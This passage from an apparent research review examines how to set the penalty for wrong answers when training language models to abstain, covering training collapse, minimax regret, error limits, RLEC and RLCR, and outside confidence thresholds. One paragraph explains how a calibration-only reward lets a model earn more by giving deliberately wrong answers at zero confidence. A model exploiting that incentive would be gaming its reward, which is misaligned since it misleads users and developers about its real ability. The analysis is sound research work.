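Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the model must become accurate enough before abstentions replace its answers. They tested this on a logic task with two possible verdicts. One verdict always earned a fixed reward, much as abstaining does. The other earned a larger reward, but only if a program accepted the model's justification. In a second set of runs, the justified verdict earned its reward at random, with a probability equal to the original model's success rate. The average reward was the same in both sets at first, but in the second set improvement did not raise it. When the larger reward was 5% below its break-even level, all four models trained with the checking program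 gave the justified verdict less often at first and then recovered. By the end, they gave it on 68% to 85% of the questions where it was correct, compared with 1% or less for all four models trained with random rewards.

This makes it hard to predict the effect of a penalty near the break-even point. Two checked runs at 7% below break-even differed only in the order of their training questions, but ended at 76% and 35%.

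The result of training also depends on the model it starts from. On a harder version of the logic task, three models trained from the original ended at 20% to 47%. Three others, trained with the same final reward but from a version that had first practised with rewards only for valid justifications, ended at 78% to 82%. For abstention, this suggests starting with a low penalty and raising it once the model is accurate enough, although Bottman and Oblomkov did not test that schedule on the mathematics problems. The schedule would not help if accuracy levelled off below the intended threshold, as it might on difficult medical questions at λ = 99.

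*Honesty Is a Race* suggests that a race could also explain the logic puzzle results of Mohamadi and colleagues, where the model recovered from near-total abstention at λ = 10 but abstained on everything at λ = 20. The evidence for abstention itself is limited to one small model, with a single run at λ = 2.9 and no lottery for comparison.

### Why training at λ = 1 has worked

*TruthRL* and *TIAR* both trained models with the ternary reward and reduced false answers without making the models stop answering. Che and colleagues argue that these results are consistent with their theory. Both methods used λ = 1, so it makes no difference if GRPO treats every penalty as 1. The threshold was also only 50%, and the models' average accuracy may have been above it, especially when they could consult retrieved documents. Average accuracy above 50% is plausible but unconfirmed. *TIAR* notes that many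 of its 656 training questions were beyond the models' knowledge, which could have put the average below 50%.

The medical experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues are a stronger challenge to the theory because they used higher penalties. Without a penalty, their model's accuracy was about 50%, far below the 83% threshold at λ = 5, so the condition for collapse almost certainly held. Yet the model trained at λ = 5 still answered a few questions and got 87% of them right, so it had learned to pick out answers likely to be correct.

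Collapse is therefore possible, but not inevitable, when average accuracy is below the threshold. The results may differ partly because of when the models decided whether to abstain. Che and colleagues made the model choose at the start of its reply, while the models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on logic puzzles often reasoned at length before abstaining. Working through a question may help a model tell easy questions from hard ones, so the pressure to abstain on hard questions would be less likely to spread to easy ones. Until someone tests this directly, a developer can watch for collapse by regularly checking how often the model answers questions that the original model reliably got right.

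## How can a penalty be chosen when the costs are known only roughly?

Even if training works as intended, the developer still has to choose the penalty, and the evidence may narrow the true λ only to a range. The developer can choose a compromise within that range, set a limit on errors or abstentions instead of using costs, or base the penalty on the model's own results. Each of these rules still contains a judgment about costs, though it can be hard to spot.

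### Limiting the worst loss

Suppose a correct answer about warfarin is worth 100, abstaining costs nothing, and a wrong answer costs between 400 and 2,000. The true λ is then between 4 and 20, and the right threshold is between 80% and 95.2%. The minimax-regret rule picks the training penalty whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the regret from training with a threshold s is again (1 + λ)(s − t)²/2 per question. For any s within the range, the largest regret occurs at one end of the range, so the best compromise makes the two ends equally bad:

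5(s − 0.8)² = 21(0.952 − s)².

The solution is s ≈ 0.90, or λ ≈ 9.2. A shortcut is to calculate 1 + λ as the geometric mean of its two extreme values, here √(5 × 21) ≈ 10.2. The table compares a penalty of 9.2 with three others, in points per 1,000 questions.

| Penalty used | Score if true λ = 4 | Score if true λ = 20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | −220 | 244 |
| 9.2 | 74 | −2 | 26 |
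| 12 | 62 | 15 | 38 |
| 20 | 42 | 24 | 58 |

With a penalty of 9.2, the model does slightly worse than one that never answers if the true λ is 20. Raising the penalty to 9.5 would prevent this. A developer who cares about the share of attainable value lost, rather than the number of points, should choose 12, which loses 38% at either end of the range. Someone who wants the highest guaranteed score should choose 20. All three criteria are reasonable ways to limit the worst case, and the developer can't choose between them from the range alone.

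*Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (Wang and Tang, 2012) studies the most cautious version, which minimizes the largest total cost. A set of costs can be ignored if another set is at least as high in every respect. In the warfarin example, only the cost of 2,000 would count, so λ would be 20. The paper also describes a method by Liu and Zhou for ranges of costs, which gives priority to the highest cost and then considers the average.

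Wang and Tang warn against comparing totals after rescaling the costs. The ternary reward rescales them by setting the value of every correct answer to 1. The warning matters when the cost of abstaining is uncertain. Suppose a wrong answer is known to cost 2,000, but abstaining costs between 0 and 320, so the true λ again lies between 20 and 4. A correct answer is then better than abstaining by 100 units if λ is 20 and by 420 if λ is 4, so a lost point is worth about four times as much when λ is 4. In the original units, the minimax-regret threshold is halfway between 80% and 95.2%, which gives a λ of 7.1 instead of 9.2.

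The developer also has to decide where the range ends. In the survey of emergency clinicians, the acceptable risk of a cardiac event ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25, so the shortcut gives √(10,000 × 25) = 500, or a λ of 499. Only two of the 509 respondents chose 1 in 25. Without them, the range would end at 1 in 50 and λ would be about 706. The shortcut uses only the two ends of the range, so the answers in between have no effect, however many respondents agree on them. Using only the middle half of the answers gives a λ of about 315, but leaving out the extremes requires a judgment about whose opinions count.

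### Averaging over a plausible range

A developer can average over the range instead of guarding against the worst case. If a correct answer is always worth the same compared with silence, the best single penalty is the average λ. But that average depends on what the developer considers equally likely. The average λ is 12 if every λ from 4 to 20 is equally likely, but 8.4 if every threshold from 80% to 95.2% is equally likely.

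Flores and colleagues apply this idea to comparing models that report a probability. For a threshold c, they assign a penalty of c for acting on a wrong prediction and 1 − c for failing to act on a right one, then average the penalties over a plausible interval of thresholds. Suppose the interval is 80% to 95%, and a model has 90% confidence in a wrong answer. Users with thresholds from 80% to 90%, two-thirds of the interval, would accept the answer at an average penalty of 0.85, so the error adds two-thirds of 0.85, or 0.57, to the model's total. A wrong answer held with 60% confidence adds nothing, because no user with a threshold in the interval would accept it.

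The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, does count that second error. It averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the error adds 0.6² = 0.36. This is twice the average charge over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. (The paper's theorem omits the factor of two, which does not affect rankings.) The ordinary Brier score therefore weights a 5% threshold as heavily as a 90% one, even if no doctor would accept an answer with a 5% chance of being right.

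Advocates of decision curves, which plot net benefit at each threshold, had already made this objection. In 2017 Assel and colleagues, including Vickers, argued that the Brier score is unsuitable for clinical decisions because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues agree that those thresholds are implausible but think the solution is to average over a narrower range. When they reran the original examples, their restricted score gave a ranking close to that of net benefit at a 5% threshold.

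Researchers still disagree about whether averaging makes sense. A decision curve lets readers look up their own threshold, while an average can hide that one model suits cautious patients and another suits bold ones. Flores and colleagues reply that net benefit should not be averaged because it gives every detected cancer the same value, even though patients who dread the side effects of treatment gain less from a detection. Their own score keeps the harm of an untreated cancer constant and varies the burden of treatment, but it assumes that this burden is the same whether or not the patient has cancer. The ternary reward follows the net-benefit convention, so averaging it over a range of penalties gives extra weight to the high ones.

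Narrowing the interval of thresholds can reverse the ranking of models. Doctors may offer tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, to women whose risk is high enough, but guidelines have put the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict this risk. The one they had tuned to a threshold of 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best score, about 18% lower than the others. They report that moderate changes to the ends of the interval did not alter this result. A developer choosing an error penalty may have a much wider interval, and the result could then depend heavily on its ends.

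### Replacing costs with a limit

Many organisations find it easier to set a target than a cost. A hospital might ask for as many answers as possible with an error rate of at most 5%, or for the fewest errors possible while answering at least 80% of questions. Franc and colleagues prove that both targets lead to the same kind of policy as explicit costs, in which the model answers when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. If many questions lie on the threshold, the model may have to choose at random which of them to answer to meet the target exactly.

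When all errors are equally bad, a model that withholds an answer with a 90% chance of being right and gives one with an 85% chance could swap the two, which would reduce expected errors without changing coverage. The best policy leaves no such swaps, so it must use a confidence threshold. Every threshold corresponds to a λ, so a hospital that sets a limit also sets a ratio of costs, perhaps without knowing it.

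If the model's chance of being right is again spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and it answers only above a threshold s, its average error rate on those answers is (1 − s)/2. A 5% limit on that average gives s = 90% and a penalty of λ = 9. Setting the threshold at 95%, with λ = 19, would be a mistake because it applies the 5% limit to borderline answers instead of to the average.

The same limit can imply different costs for different models. A 10% limit gives the model above a threshold of 80% and a λ of 4. The specialised model has a 93% chance of being right on 800 of 1,000 questions and a 50% chance on the rest. Answering the 800 produces 56 errors, an error rate of 7%. To reach the highest coverage that the limit allows, the model should also answer 60 of the other questions, which implies a λ of 1. Its low error rate on the easy questions leaves room under the limit for guesses on the hard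 ones, although errors are just as harmful as before. A hospital with an error limit should therefore also check the accuracy of the least certain answers.

A coverage limit can also imply a surprising ratio. If the service receives 300 questions a day and the pharmacist can handle 48, she can take at most 16% of them. Under the evenly spread model, the threshold is then 16% and λ is about 0.19. This means the service is treating the harm of a wrong answer, compared with not answering, as only about a fifth of the benefit of a right one. That may be correct if a backlog would do serious harm. If not, hiring a second pharmacist would help the hospital more than changing λ.

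Fraud detection provides a real example of converting a goal into a trade-off between errors. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* uses a dataset of one million bank account applications, generated from anonymized real ones. The goal is to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of legitimate applications, and no cost had been specified for either error. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on handing fraud cases to people, uses the same goal and notes that it implicitly sets a trade-off between the two errors.

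The researchers trained a classifier and found that it met the 5% cap when it flagged every application with at least a 5.1% chance of fraud. That threshold implies that a false alarm is 0.051/0.949 = 0.054 times as bad as a missed fraud, so missing a fraud is about 19 times as bad as wrongly flagging a customer. (The paper gives the ratio as 0.057, which does not match its own threshold.) The researchers acknowledge that another classifier would imply a different ratio for the same task, and they also test ratios five times higher and five times lower. A bank that adopted the cap could compare the figure of 19 with its own costs. If a typical fraud costs it 200 times as much as an annoyed customer, the cap is too strict.

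Some rules are said to need neither costs nor limits. In *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022) propose that a classifier's rejected predictions should be right no more than about half the time, allowing for chance. Among the thresholds that pass this test on validation data, they choose the one that gives the highest accuracy on the remaining predictions.

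We can apply the 50% test to the models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with different penalties. On the mathematics problems that each penalized model usually declined, the unpenalized model was right 34% of the time for λ = 1, 41% for λ = 2, 55% for λ = 5 and 75% for λ = 10. Penalties of 1 and 2 would therefore pass the test, and 5 and 10 would fail. On the medical questions, the figures were 38%, 44% and 48% for penalties of 1, 2 and 5, so all three would pass. The results differ between the two domains because the unpenalized model's accuracy differs, not because the test accounts for the harm an error would do to a patient. The test implicitly sets a cost ratio by treating one avoided error as worth one lost correct answer.

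### Tuning on development data

The later version of *Honesty over Accuracy* calls the choice of λ empirical and recommends basing it on development data, which are questions set aside from training. This is good advice for choosing the penalty used in training, which can differ from the true penalty. In the logic puzzle experiment, for example, the model trained at λ = 10 was the better choice even when the true penalty for an error was 20.

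Tuning can also be combined with a range of costs. The table shows each mathematics model's regret compared with the best of the five, calculated from the published scores. The average weights true penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 equally.

| Training penalty | Average regret | Largest regret | Largest regret if true λ is 5 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
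| 2 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.134 | 0.250 | 0.055 |

Over the full range, averaging favours the model trained with a penalty of 2, and minimax regret narrowly favours the one trained at 5. If only penalties of 5 and 10 are plausible, the model trained at 10 is clearly best. For the medical questions, with true penalties of 1, 2 or 5, both rules favour the model trained at 5. At worst, it scores 5.3 points per hundred questions below the best available model, compared with 11.6 for the model trained at 2.

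The developer can't use development data to decide which columns to include, though. A team that tries several penalties and keeps the one with a "reasonable" abstention rate has in effect set a coverage limit and accepted whatever cost ratio it implies.

Evaluating a model under a high penalty also takes a lot of data. Suppose a model answers 1,000 development questions and has a true error rate of 1%. It will typically make between 7 and 13 errors. At λ = 99, 7 errors give an average score of +0.30 per question and 13 give −0.30, so the model can look useful or harmful by chance alone. Picking the best of several models on the same questions makes this worse, because the winner may have been lucky. Mohamadi and colleagues selected their mathematics models on the same validation problems they report, and they note that a separate test set would be cleaner.

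### Rewards based on the model's ability

Other methods use the model's success rate to set the reward for abstaining, so the developer doesn't have to estimate any costs. *TIAR* starts from a reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers to a question that are correct. Abstaining therefore earns 0.6 if the model gets 20% of its attempts right and loses 0.6 if it gets 80% right.

Answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and abstaining has an expected reward of 1 − 2p, so abstaining is better when p is below 50%. The ordinary ternary reward with λ = 1 has the same threshold. The new reward doubles the difference between the two choices, which may help the model learn faster, but the threshold stays at 50% however much harm an error would do.

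*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, AWA-RL, to train models that search Wikipedia before answering. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Abstaining earns 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's success rate before this training and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. The method lowers the reward if the model abstains more than expected and raises it if it abstains less.

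The ability-based reward seems to help training. When the researchers trained a model from scratch with a fixed abstention reward of only 0.05, it refused 99.9% of questions. With the ability-based reward and γ = 0.2, it refused 25% and got 46% right. A model that had first learned from examples of good searches did better still, and the researchers could use it to compare different values of γ.

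| Courage factor γ | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |

Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it scores highest on a measure that combines overall accuracy with accuracy when answering. Compared with γ = 1, it produces 7.1 more correct answers and 12 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so it is better only if λ is below about 0.6. If λ were 4, all three models would do worse than one that never answered. Choosing this measure therefore implies a judgment about how harmful wrong answers are, which a reader could easily miss.

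They acknowledge that developers still have to tune γ by hand, and warn that the method might encourage more refusals on subjects where models tend to be weak, such as minority cultures and less widely used languages. An ability-based reward could still be useful early in training, to keep the model answering, before the developer switches to a cost-based penalty.

### When better cost data are worth paying for

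A developer could pay for a study of the costs before choosing a penalty. The study is worth at most the average regret it would remove. Suppose λ is either 4 or 20, with equal probability, and the model's chance of being right is again spread evenly. Without more information, the best penalty is the average, 12. This causes a regret of 38 points per 1,000 questions if λ is 4 and 9 points if it is 20, or about 23 on average. If each point is worth $50, learning the true λ would be worth about $1,170 per 1,000 questions. A $50,000 study could then pay for itself within a year at a service that answers 100,000 questions a year, but not at one that answers 10,000.

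A study has value only if some plausible result would change what the model does. For the specialised model, every λ between 1 and 13.3 leads to the same policy of answering only the 800 easier questions, so narrowing λ from a range of 4–12 to exactly 7 would achieve nothing. But if λ could be either 4 or 20, the model should answer all 800 at 4 and none at 20. Knowing which value is correct would be worth about 188 points per 1,000 questions, eight times as much as for the evenly spread model. The study would only have to establish whether λ is above or below 13.3, which may be much cheaper than estimating it precisely.

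The mathematics models show the same contrast. If the true λ is from 1 to 5, the model trained at 2 scores at most 0.9 points per hundred problems below the best of the five models, so better cost data would help little. If λ is equally likely to be 5 or 10, knowing which would add about 2.8 points per hundred.

Some costs are also easier to study than others. Finding the rare disasters may require tracing thousands of errors, while a few weeks of observation in a clinic could show what users do after the model abstains. In the warfarin example, raising the abstention cost from 0 to 300 lowered λ from 20 to 4.25, so a developer with a small research budget might do best to start by studying what users do after abstentions.

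## Can the choice be left until the model is used?

Even a good study of the costs gives the developer one penalty for many different users. In the warfarin example, the right threshold was about 95% with a pharmacist at the next desk and 81% in a rural clinic at night. The developer can't see which setting a question comes from, but the clinic knows its own situation and could write the penalty into the prompt, perhaps for a model trained to follow it. Or the model could attach a probability to every answer, and the clinic's software could show only the answers above the clinic's threshold.

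### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Writing the penalty into the prompt takes almost no effort, but it has had little effect on most of the models tested. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions from MedQA and graduate science questions from GPQA. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and 3, and Kimi K2. The prompt either mentioned no penalty or set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed "I don't know", and told the model to maximize its expected score.

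On the medical questions, no model abstained in about 70,000 responses, although between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate loses about 5 points per question. On the science questions, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with no penalty and 21% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 2% to 11%. But at that penalty a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, and no model got more than about three-quarters of these questions right.

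The models' reasoning about the stakes was sometimes correct. On an ambiguous question about salaries, with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that "I don't know" was the safest reply and wrote it out, but then gave a wrong number as its final answer.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten mostly newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and also asked each model how confident it was. Abstention barely changed with the penalty, even when the prompt told the model to use its confidence to decide. Stated confidence barely changed either. That is what we should want, because a penalty does not alter the chance that an answer is right, but the researchers count it as a second failure to respond to costs.

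They then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and was off by an average of about 50 percentage points.

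Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, also tried penalties low enough that a model should never abstain. They gave four-option questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. On a scale where a correct answer earns 1 point, the penalties for a wrong answer were 8, 4, 1/4 and 1/8. At the two lowest penalties, even a random guess gains points on average. The models answered too often at the high penalties and still refused some questions at the low ones.

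In one extreme version, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could lower the score but never raise it. The models refused 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When the researchers offered the same bet without a question to answer, the models refused it 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently work out that the bet was bad, but usually didn't when they were also trying to solve a problem.

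Scores improved when the steps were split across three prompts, so that the model answered the question, then rated its confidence, then decided whether to give that answer or refuse. At a penalty of 8, this raised the average score from −0.57 to −0.16 on the medical questions and from −3.47 to −1.31 on GPQA. Listing the same steps in a single prompt did not reliably help. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also improved with separate prompts on GPQA, though both stayed below zero. At low penalties, separate prompts made the scores slightly worse because the models kept refusing. Wu and colleagues suggest removing the option to refuse when guessing would score better on average.

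The newest model in these three studies, Gemini 3 Flash, dates from December 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may respond better. Prompts can change how often a model abstains. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would count, its abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 63% to 1.5%. But an instruction to guess is much easier to follow than a penalty that requires the model to withhold answers at 92% confidence and give them at 94%.

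### Training one model for every penalty

A developer could train the model to follow a stated penalty by varying the penalty from question to question and using it to score each answer. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 chosen at random and stated in the prompt. The model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately for each penalty.

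The single model behaved much as if the penalty were always 3.6, the average of the five. A model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same average reward as it would with a fixed penalty of 3.6. Learning one policy for that average is easier than learning five, and the model seems to have learned the easier solution first. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one meant to adapt to the stated penalty.

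Jiayun Wu and colleagues had a similar failure in 2025 with a method called Explicit Risk Thresholding. The prompt stated a randomly chosen confidence target p, and a wrong answer lost p/(1 − p) points, the penalty λ for that threshold. The trained model's error rate hardly changed with the target. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise from training on so many targets at once, but He and colleagues blame the division step in GRPO, which hides the size of the penalty in most groups of replies. Raising the group size from 8 to 16 did not solve the problem.

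RLEC, the method of He and colleagues, leaves out the division. A wrong answer at a target of 99% then loses 99 points, so high targets would dominate training. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a target p by (1 − p)^b. The table shows the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer. Abstaining always earns 0.

| Target p | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 and −1 | +0.71 and −0.71 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
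| 90% | +1 and −9 | +0.32 and −2.85 | +0.1 and −0.9 |

At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine times what a correct one gains whatever the value of b, so changing b doesn't move the threshold. It only changes how much high targets influence training. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1. Large penalties at the start teach the model to distinguish the targets, and smaller ones later keep training stable. When b was fixed at 1 throughout, the model hardly distinguished the targets.

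He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions with targets of up to 90%, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, the model responded to differences of just one percentage point between targets, including targets up to 95% that it had not seen in training. The number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of correct ones. The training did little harm to the model's underlying ability. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained in the ordinary way.

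This is the best evidence so far that one model can follow a stated target, but 81% is well short of 90%, which a model following Chow's rule would exceed on average. The problem was worst on hard factual questions. On a verified version of SimpleQA, even a model with 30 billion parameters scored below zero on average across the targets. A target of 95% corresponds to a λ of only 19, while the median emergency clinician's answer implied 399. He and colleagues also trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

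The division step can't explain every failure. Mohamadi and colleagues used a form of GRPO without it, and their model still largely ignored the stated penalty. They may have stopped training too early, since they report results up to step 150, whereas the RLEC model trained for almost 600 steps and began to treat the 90% target differently only about halfway through.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) describes another weak result without the division. After training Qwen3-14B on questions with varying thresholds, the researchers raised the stated threshold from 65% to 85%. Coverage on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, fell by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a control model whose training reward had ignored the stated threshold. The reward was the same as RLEC's with b fixed at 1, the setting that also failed for He and colleagues. With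 this reward, the gap between a correct and a wrong answer is always one point, so if every sampled reply is an answer, the group provides no information about the threshold. The training was also short, with 504 questions per run, and results varied widely between runs, so the study doesn't show what longer training could achieve.

### Reporting confidence and deciding outside the model

The model does not have to apply the threshold itself. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

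y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.1, a wrong answer loses only 0.01. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the average reward is highest when the model reports c = q. A separate program then shows the answer if c is above the user's threshold and withholds it otherwise. The wider method of Jiayun Wu and colleagues, behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning, also rewards models for calibration.

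RLCR in effect trains the model for every threshold at once. Suppose that at threshold p, a correct answer earns 1 − p, a wrong one loses p, and a withheld one earns 0. The program shows an answer with confidence c at every threshold from 0 to c. He and colleagues add up the scores over those thresholds:

∫₀ᶜ (y − p) dp = cy − c²/2.

The RLCR reward is exactly twice this amount. A developer who uses it still chooses which thresholds matter, because it gives equal weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%.

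Equal weighting works poorly in high-stakes fields. Suppose a model reports 100% confidence in answers that are right 93% of the time. Its average score is only 0.07², or about 0.005 points, worse than if it had reported 93%, so training does little to correct the error. But a user with a λ of 99 would see those answers and lose an average of 6 points on each. A developer who expected such users could give more weight to errors at high confidence, but would then need a rough idea, before training, of how harmful errors would be.

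### Why correct answers need their own reward

Che and colleagues recommend this kind of training because a model that always answers cannot learn to abstain on every question. They also show that rewarding calibration alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the reward is just 1 − (c − y)² and the model reports its true chance q of being correct, its average reward is 1 − q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0 or 1. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

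The remedy is to add α points for each correct answer. The table shows the average reward for a perfectly calibrated model.

| Chance of being right | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With α = 1, which is equivalent to RLCR, a better answer always earns more, but the incentive to improve fades as the chance of being right approaches zero. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a value above 1 and used 2 in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had led it to stop answering under the ternary reward. This time coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

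In these runs, a small added component calculated the confidence from the model's internal state. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model states in words. They cite evidence that such statements reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is correct.

### Confidence thresholds compared with trained abstention

Postponing the choice is less attractive if it makes the model worse at whatever threshold the user picks. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the models they had trained separately for each penalty to a single RLCR model with the threshold applied outside it. The table shows the percentage of MATH problems that each approach answered correctly, answered incorrectly or left unanswered.

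| Penalty λ | Threshold t | RLCR: right / wrong / withheld | Separate models: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 |

The two approaches are close at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 the separate model gives 20 more correct answers per hundred problems with almost the same number of errors. The RLCR model's confidence was too coarse. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, because hardly any answers had a confidence between those values, but raising it to 91% withheld another 41% of the answers. He et al. noticed the same weakness in their own RLCR model, which reported confidence only in steps of 0.1. Such a model withholds the same answers at every threshold between 90%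 and 100%, including the 92.9% and 95.2% thresholds in the warfarin example.

In the comparison, RLCR scored better than RLEC when the model had 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214, averaged over questions and targets) but worse when it had 30 billion (0.236 against 0.261). Neither method is clearly better on this evidence, although RLEC could reach lower error rates by abstaining more.

The case for outside thresholds is stronger when the confidence comes from something other than the model's own words. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared trained abstention with outside thresholds on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They adjusted each threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions, since answering fewer can by itself lower a model's error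 rate.

Of the questions on which the TruthRL model abstained, the original model would have got 84% wrong. An outside threshold based on the probability of the answer's words did much worse, at 59%, but one based on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 85%. TruthRL still made fewer errors than the outside threshold because its training had also made its answers more accurate.

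The researchers therefore trained a model only for accuracy, then applied an outside threshold to the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. At equal coverage, this method's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from the one reasoning model; on the other two, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower. The two methods were roughly equal on errors, but only the outside threshold let the user choose the coverage. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards equivalent to penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3, its coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

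A developer who wants to leave the choice open should therefore train a model that always answers. An outside threshold can make any model abstain more often, but it can't recover answers the model has learned not to give. The developer should also fit the classifier after the accuracy training, because Zhang and colleagues found that this training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative.

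### What the user still has to supply

An outside threshold can use information that nobody had during training, such as how many questions are already waiting for the pharmacist. A hospital's software could update the threshold every few minutes. It could also adjust the threshold to the model's answer, requiring more confidence for a reassurance than for a warning about an interaction. A single target in the prompt can't be adjusted this way, because the user has to state it before the model answers.

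But somebody still has to estimate the costs. A clinic can estimate the abstention cost better than the developer can, because it knows who is available after an abstention and how quickly they reply. It is in a worse position to estimate the harm from errors, because one clinic will rarely see the disasters that account for most of the average harm. It could combine its own abstention cost with an outside estimate of harm. A patient typing a question into a chatbot is unlikely to supply either figure, so the developer still needs to choose a default threshold, which raises all the same difficulties as choosing a fixed penalty.

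The threshold also works only if the confidence is calibrated for the user's questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested this by calibrating confidence on TriviaQA and applying the same calibration to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. If the calibration carries over, fewer than 35% of the answers shown at a threshold of 65% should be wrong.

| Source of confidence | Wrong on TriviaQA | Wrong on NQ-Open |
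|---|---|---|
| Original model, calibrated | 23.0% | 63.2% |
| Separately trained selector, calibrated | 16.2% | 45.7% |

The researchers trained a copy of the model, called the selector, to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. On TriviaQA, across thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector was clearly better than the original model's confidence. It showed more answers (30.9% against 20.2%), and fewer of them were wrong. On NQ-Open it still scored slightly below zero, which is the score of a system that never answers. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, but correcting the cases that a person reviewed did not bring the score above zero.

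Both datasets contain short factual questions, and a clinic's questions could differ from the calibration data much more than these two sets differ from each other. Models trained with a fixed penalty have the same weakness, as the MedQA results for the medical model trained at λ = 1 showed. With an outside threshold, the clinic can at least recalibrate the confidence without retraining the model, if it has enough of its own questions with known answers. The experiments used 500 such questions for thresholds of 65% and 85%. A threshold of 99% would need far more, because errors would be so rare.

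## Who should set the penalty?

Somebody has to specify the costs, whether the penalty is used in training or a clinic's software applies a threshold afterwards. That could be the developer, the organisation that deploys the model, a professional body, a regulator or the user. None of them knows all the costs, and most would not bear them in full.

| Who | What they know | What they gain or lose | Whom they answer to |
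|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's accuracy; errors that customers report | Sales if the model is useful; lawsuits and bad publicity if it is wrong | Shareholders, customers, courts |
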